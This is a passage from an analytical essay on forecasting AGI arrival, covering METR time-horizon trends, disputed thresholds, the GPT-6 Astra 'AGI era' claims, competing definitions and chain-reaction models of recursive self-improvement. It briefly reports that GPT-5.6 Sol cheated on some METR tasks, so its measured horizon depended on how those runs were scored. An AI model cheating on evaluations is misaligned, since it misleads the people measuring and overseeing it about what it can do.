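- 167 hours is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away, which takes about 490 days
- 2,000 hours is log₂(2,000/12), or 7.4, doublings away, which takes about 950 days

Counting from February 2026, those dates fall in June 2027 and September 2028.

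METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours grows to a working month after 7 months, in summer 2027, and to a working year after 20 months, in summer 2028. These dates are within about two months of the earlier forecast.

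### What a disagreement about the threshold costs

People disagree about which time horizon, if any, would amount to AGI. Suppose one forecaster chooses threshold *A*₁ and another chooses a higher one, *A*₂. Subtracting one arrival time from the other removes the current level:

difference in dates = log₂(*A*₂/*A*₁) × *D*

A working year is twelve times a working month, so choosing one over the other costs log₂(12), or about 3.6, doublings. How long that takes depends entirely on the pace:

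| Quantity | Doubling or halving time | Cost of a twelvefold disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, November 2026 pace | 3.6 months | 13 months |
| Time horizon, worked example | 129 days | 15 months |
| Time horizon, average since 2019 | 196 days | 23 months |
| US cancer death rate since 1991 | 53 years to halve | 190 years |
| Power of chemical explosives | about 500 years | about 1,800 years |

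The last two rows use figures from earlier sections. If the cancer death rate keeps falling at its pace since 1991, it will reach half its 1991 level around 2044 and a quarter around 2098. Two people who disagree about whether half or a quarter counts as "cured" would therefore forecast dates about half a century apart. For a time horizon that doubles every 129 days, even a thousandfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only three and a half years.

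A vague endpoint makes a forecast much less uncertain when progress is fast than when it is slow. This is probably the best reason to keep forecasting an incremental goal even when nobody agrees where it ends. But it holds only if the people who disagree about the endpoint have the same quantity in mind. If one of them cares about something that the time horizon doesn't capture, their dates could differ by any amount.

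In practice, forecasters revise both the threshold and the doubling time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. After seeing Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the 80% horizon was then about an hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, these changes reduce the simple formula's forecast from 69 months to 44. The lower threshold accounts for about 9 months of the 25-month reduction, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the group's model has other parts.

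By August the group had become less comfortable with the method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call its weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They don't know which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They also report strong disagreement about whether growth should be faster than exponential.

That second dispute matters more for distant thresholds. If every doubling takes 129 days, the horizon goes from 12 hours to a working month in about 490 days and to a working year in about 950. If the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, those times fall to about 425 and 700 days, and the horizon passes every finite threshold within 1,290 days. If each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in about 1,320 days.

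### How well anyone knows the current level

An error in the current level shifts the forecast date as much as an error of the same ratio in the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than twelve. That adds about as much uncertainty to the date as not knowing whether the threshold should be a working month or a working year. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

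The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point on the curve. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

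Small choices in the analysis also have large effects near the top of the suite. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on the scoring of runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The difference is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months at 129 days per doubling.

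The growth rate is more robust than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which is one likely source of such an error.

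The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

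Some of the fast growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, may therefore have come from crossing an easy stretch. But this can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in early 2025, beyond the flat region, and horizons then doubled about every hundred days to reach 12 hours by February 2026.

### 50% success and 80% success

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, though it is a natural midpoint for a curve. The first published estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 14.5 hours at 50% and only about one hour at 80%. At 129 days per doubling, growing by that ratio of almost 14 takes around 16 months. METR has found similar growth at both success rates. If that continues, models should reach each threshold about 16 months later at 80% than at 50%.

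This method doesn't work for more demanding standards. Extending the same fitted curve to 99% success gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about nine seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable that far out. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

Real work seems to be harder for AI than the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Faisal reports that the task length Naam found for 80% success was 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

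If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, ratios of that size would delay each date by about a year and a half. Naam argues that real-world horizons grow much more slowly, which would make the delay keep growing. The evidence for slower growth is a few months of data from OpenAI, and an 80% horizon is hard to measure on real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible for anyone, no system can reach 80% at any task length. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use METR's chart to forecast when whole jobs will be automated.

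### When the trend changes

The threshold model assumes a stable growth rate, apart from noise that averages out. A lasting change in the rate doesn't average out, and the choice of which years to fit already makes a large difference:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | From 12 to 167 hours | From 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
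| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The fastest and slowest trends reach a working-year horizon more than two years apart, which is longer than the gap between the two thresholds on any one trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which alone spreads the date by about thirteen months.

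Forecasters who watch the trend closely have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, but there had been no very large jump.

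The next error was an underestimate. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours the following month, so only one more doubling in ten months would bring the time horizon to 24 hours, and doublings were taking about four months. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

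With the year not quite over, November's reading of about a working week falls between the two guesses, at the top of Cotra's original range. METR had changed the tasks again, so the two levels aren't strictly comparable, but going from 12 hours to 40 in nine months would mean a doubling about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months in the same news report. The episode suggests giving a single new reading less weight than Cotra did in March, especially when its confidence interval spans a factor of twelve.

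Cotra also gives a reason growth might become faster than exponential. People can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but they can usually divide a month-long project into parts, and they can nearly always divide one that takes years. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. If it works even partly, a time horizon measured in years is a poor measure of difficulty, and moving from month-long to year-long tasks is easier than a logarithmic scale implies.

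A bigger change in the trend may already be under way, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study from inside one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By that summary, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the figure.

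The estimate changed forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In a threshold model, doubling the measured pace halves the time left, so a forecast like this is no more reliable than the latest estimate of the pace.

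### Work that a computer can't score

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the results show how much the time horizon leaves out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

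Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, and human times for most of the new suite are estimates. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Forecasters who include this kind of judgment in their definition of AGI therefore have no current level or growth rate to put into the formula.

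## Whether AGI can be given a completion date

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips were used to train it, both said that AGI was here. Anyone counting the years since 1956 without AGI had to decide whether to stop the count at 69.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a briefing for reporters before the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also reports his guess that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

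News outlets differed on how much Brockman had claimed. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the statement to the company, but the story presents the arrival of AGI as Brockman's personal belief. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is stronger than the remarks the article takes from the Washington Post, in which Brockman says "I think we're there" and leaves readers to decide for themselves.

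Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, which is not the same as claiming it is AGI. The best reading is that OpenAI made no formal declaration but that its president thinks AGI has arrived.

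Brockman was vaguer about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement, he says that most people's threshold for AGI falls somewhere around the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. He says OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Someone coding this for a dataset would have to record an interval rather than a single date.

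On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, but he didn't define AGI. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), it was at least his third such announcement. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but Fridman's test was whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have also used top-tier scores on professional exams in many fields as a standard. According to TechSpot, he described the milestone as senseless on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release.

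Other people had already chosen earlier dates. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the day were AGI because they could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do. In February 2026, a post called *AGI is Here* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI".

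| Claimed date | Who | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Models do things they weren't directly trained to do |
| February 2026 | *AGI is Here* | Models reason, plan, pursue goals and can attempt most human tasks |
| March 2026 | Huang | An AI could build a billion-dollar company |
| September 2026 | Brockman and Huang | None given |
| Not yet | Critics of the September claims | Several |

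Counting from 1956, the claimed completion dates for AGI give durations of 67 to 70 years. The difference would hardly matter to a historian adding AGI to a table of past technologies. But a forecaster asking about the next ten years can't use the table to determine whether AGI has already been achieved.

### Testing Astra

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with proposed tests for general intelligence and concluded that no test is generally accepted. The proposals range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

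An end-date rule must also specify whether to count the combined achievements of a company's models or require a single model to do everything. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and check it.

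Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and discover the goal, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, because the result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

- 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write
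- 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations

Either score can be defended. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and using one harness for every company makes comparisons fair. But a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would probably do worse too. Strands Agents, a software project testing its own product, reports that a different harness also raised Claude Opus 5's score, from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the rule for AGI were "solves ARC-AGI-3", the completion date would depend on which harness the rule specified.

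With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But Davidson's definition also requires the software to cost no more than a person, and Astra cost far more. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

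ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to call it AGI. When it launched its test, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### The critics' replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus himself had set out a test in 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

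Some of the ten tasks are ordinary for an educated adult, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning a new video game within hours. Another is turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which OpenAI says Astra did with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. But three of the tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. There are only seven others, so a system can't reach eight without doing work at a level that very few people ever achieve. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is reasonable, although a great merit of the bet is that its terms were fixed before Astra existed.

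Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, looked instead at the easiest tasks. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked a model to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and that it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. The model was GPT-5.6, so the story is weak evidence about Astra.

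Halperin's story does point to something most definitions of AGI leave out, which is how reliably the machine has to work on its own. The required success rate matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%.

Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, wants a different kind of test. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from less reading. Astra's scores, however high, can't show whether it meets that standard, because they measure what it can do after training, not how much training it needed.

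### Five rules for the end date

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns something that matters outside a laboratory. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The work also changes as machines take it over. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and machines now do most of what they did, but nobody considers farm machinery close to AGI. A coder using this definition needs a fixed list of jobs from a particular year.

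OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. That doesn't mean Astra did badly on the test, but it is an odd gap in the case for AGI from the company that chose this definition.

Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which he expects to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Roytburg cites work by two MIT economists who found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. Interest rates are useful evidence about what investors expect, but software could outperform people at most work for years before businesses reorganized around it.

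In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris defined several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains that they rated the chatbots of the time as "emerging" AGI, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. The researchers didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must do to count as general. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, judged that AI was still at the first level. Someone coding a completion date for AGI could use these levels to date each one separately, but would then have to decide which level people meant by AGI.

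*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Bengio et al., 2025) defines human-level AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, released 29 months later, got 57%, a rise of about a point a month. Continuing that line gives 90% in spring 2028 and 100% in early 2029. Two scores make a poor trend, but at this rate a ten-point disagreement over the pass mark would shift the date by about ten months. The total can also hide gaps, since a system could score 90% with zero on one ability. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

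The last two rules come from questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and are much more specific. Anthony (2020) wrote the weaker one, which covers the first "weakly general" system. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore an old Atari game.

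Specific rules can fail when the test they name is no longer held. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Someone could still hold an equivalent contest, but until they do, the weaker AGI question may stay open whatever AI can do. In mid-2026 Metaculus still listed that question as open, with a median date of June 2028. The previous autumn the median had been October 2027, so the forecast slipped by eight months during a period of rapid progress. One plausible reason is that the test is difficult to arrange.

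The stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the Metaculus question. The system must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari, according to Forecasting AI Futures. Software that matched people at every cognitive task would satisfy Davidson's definition but not this question's criteria if robots were still clumsy. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* recently estimated a date of April 15, 2030.

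| Rule | Latest status | What a coder still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No formal declaration | Which jobs, from which year |
| DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", in Todd's view before Astra | Which tasks, how many and which rung |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 at 57% | Whether one very low score disqualifies a system |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Open in mid-2026, median June 2028 | Who will hold the Turing test |
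| Metaculus, stronger question | Estimate of April 2030 | Whether robotics belongs in AGI |

### A contract that needed a date

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to agree on a date for AGI, because Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to say when that would be. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

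The panel never had to rule. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced new terms based on fixed dates. Its license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The term AGI doesn't appear in the announcement. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing supports that inference.

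The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that nobody could have put a date on AGI. Lawyers who need a checkable rule will choose something accountants can measure, as they did with the profit test, but a very good product could make $100 billion in profit without anyone calling it generally intelligent.

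### How wording moves a forecast

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field, and their forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were phrased. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

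An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. In the previous year's survey the gap was 104 years, between 2060 and 2164. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that the occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away.

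In October 2025, by comparison, the medians for the two Metaculus questions were October 2027 and June 2033, less than six years apart. The latest medians, which come from different months, are less than two years apart. Metaculus forecasters can see both questions and read exact criteria, and they may also expect progress so fast that a harder test adds little time. Whatever the reason, someone quoting an "expert forecast for AGI" from 2023 could have been off by decades just by choosing the wrong question.

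### Clear from afar, vague on arrival

AGI has so many definitions that some people call it an empty concept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that a destination can be clear from afar even if it becomes vague on arrival. A commenter on *AGI is Here* makes the same argument with the question "Which way is my house?", which has a straightforward answer from across the city but not from the yard.

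This is a good defense of the word as it was used for most of the field's history. In 1956, a gap of a couple of years between two definitions would have been trivial next to a seventy-year wait. Going by the Metaculus medians, the stronger test is now more than twice as far off as the weaker one. Brockman and Marcus can therefore agree about most of what Astra does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

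The comparison is limited because the researchers in the 2023 survey were, by their own estimates, still some way from the goal. They understood well enough what they were working toward but not how long it would take, and they gave dates 69 years apart for what should have been the same event.

Another commenter on the post relays an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends hike up a mountain into a cloud. Nobody can say at which step they entered it, and that may not matter, but at some point they need to rope themselves together. A forecaster could likewise choose an end-date rule by asking what somebody would do differently once the rule was met. A government worried about automated AI research and a worker worried about wages need different rules, and neither needs to settle what AGI means.

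### When the only datum is "not yet"

Davidson's model takes one input a year, whether AGI exists. If a forecaster decides that Astra doesn't qualify, the estimated yearly chance falls only from 1/369 to 1/370, using his central first-trial probability of 1/300. If the forecaster decides that Astra does qualify, AGI has arrived and there is nothing left to forecast. The model has no way to represent a year in which informed people disagreed about whether a system was AGI.

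A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AGI has already arrived, and otherwise accepts the model's 2.6% for 2027–2036, gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.026, or about 22%, for AGI by 2036. Nearly all of that comes from the 20%, which didn't come from the model. The calculation makes sense only if the definition of AGI is fixed and the forecaster is unsure what Astra can do. If the forecaster is unsure what "AGI" means, a separate forecast for each meaning is clearer.

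The model doesn't separate those meanings by itself. No system has yet reached the 90th-percentile level on DeepMind's scale, earned a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, or assembled the model Ferrari. All three milestones get the same 2.6% unless the forecaster chooses a different *N* for each, even though they differ in difficulty and the last requires a robot that can handle physical objects.

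No choice of *N* can match what forecasters now expect. In the yearly version of the model, the median remaining wait is *N* + *n* − 1 years. After 70 failures, even Laplace's very optimistic *N* = 2 gives 71 years, which puts the median in 2097. The Metaculus estimate for the stronger question is 2030. For the 2023 survey, *N* = 27 reproduces the researchers' date of 2116 for all occupations, but no value from 2 upward gives a median before 2091, which is still well after their date of 2047 for all tasks. People who expect AGI soon may be wrong, but they are clearly considering rising test scores and time horizons as well as the number of years that have passed without AGI.

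2026 still looks like a failed year under Davidson's own definition, because Astra cost far more than people on ARC-AGI-3, which the definition doesn't allow. A forecaster can count the failure and move on to *n* = 70, but should also record which parts of the definition Astra missed and by how much, since that is more useful for a 2036 forecast than the seventieth failure.

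## Whether a sharp threshold lies ahead and which comparisons survive

Forecasters who compare AGI with the atomic bomb assume that AI will change suddenly at some point, whatever people call the result. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether AI's capabilities will keep growing smoothly, whether their effects on everyone else will be smooth, and whether either answer would change the forecast date for AGI.

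Past technologies have combined gradual and sudden change in every possible way:

| | Gradual effects | Sudden effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth in capability | Contact lenses | Speech recognition |
| A jump in capability | High-temperature superconductors | The atomic bomb |

The superconductor that physicists found in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the earlier temperature trend, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but most electrical equipment still doesn't use superconductors.

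AI has mostly been in the top row. Willison (2026) wrote in January that the latest coding models were only a little better than the previous ones, but that the change "tips across an invisible capability line" and makes much harder problems solvable. By contrast, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades, daily life went on much as before.

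Since Davidson defines AGI by ability and cost, a jump in capability worth five years of progress would bring AGI five years closer. Sudden effects would change the date only if they changed the pace of AI research, and that possibility is the main reason anyone expects a threshold.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

OpenAI's o3 model set off an earlier round of claims about AGI in 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". The Manhattan Project had a sensible endpoint because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the war, then world politics, almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor such immediate effects.

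Narayanan and Kapoor think people could identify AGI only in retrospect, because every kind of definition has a flaw. Some definitions depend on impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. But whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, and not just on the software. Other definitions depend on how the system works inside, which is hard to observe. Most depend on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful.

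Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AGI's effects to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. They don't think the first country to build AGI would gain lasting power, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and they estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. They think people can keep control by withholding power, however capable AI becomes.

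Their prediction about recognizing AGI has held up well. When executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, informed people looked at the same model and disagreed. The argument about slow effects is plausible for hospitals and law firms, but it doesn't bear on when software first meets a definition like Davidson's, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI next year.

The argument is also weakest for the industry that matters most to the date. AI companies can adopt their own products without waiting for a supplier or a regulator. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly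 on Claude's own ratings, but even allowing for a large error, the change took months rather than decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to slow AI research, but they admit they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might have some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for it. They think definitions of AGI don't help with this, since a system could meet one while still being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting one.

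### The chain-reaction argument

The best-known argument for a threshold also draws on nuclear physics. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the pile of uranium and graphite in which physicists ran the first chain reaction in 1942. Each fission in a pile causes *k* further fissions on average. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The 1942 pile reached a *k* of about 1.0006.

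Yudkowsky argued that there is a big difference between an AI whose improvements each lead to 0.9994 more and one whose improvements each lead to 1.0006 more. In the first case, one improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the process stops, while in the second the process can continue indefinitely. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) later described the open question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces.

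Crossing this threshold might not look sudden. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which is 19 hours if a round takes a minute and 96 years if it takes a month.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and that one will already speed up research. He therefore expected large effects early, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

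The physics of a pile gives Christiano some support. If a pile below the threshold has an outside source of neutrons, it multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*). Treating human researchers as the outside source, AI would multiply their progress as follows:

| *k* | Progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

Researchers would notice a tenfold speed-up well before *k* reached 1. But the last steps matter far more than the early ones, so anyone who extended the early speed-ups in a straight line would badly underestimate the later ones. The formula also puts no limit on how fast *k* can rise, so Yudkowsky could still be right that the warning period will be too short to be much use.

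Even above the threshold, growth depends on how long each round takes, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that capability can go to infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, which requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research double computing speed in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

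Real training runs and chip factories have some minimum cycle time. If no doubling could take less than a month, Solomonoff's doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then one month each. From then on, growth would be extremely fast but exponential, with no date at which it becomes infinite. Ord finds this kind of pattern plausible, and he warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. He also shows that no one can confirm or rule out a true explosion from growth rates over a limited period, so people might cross this threshold without being able to say when.

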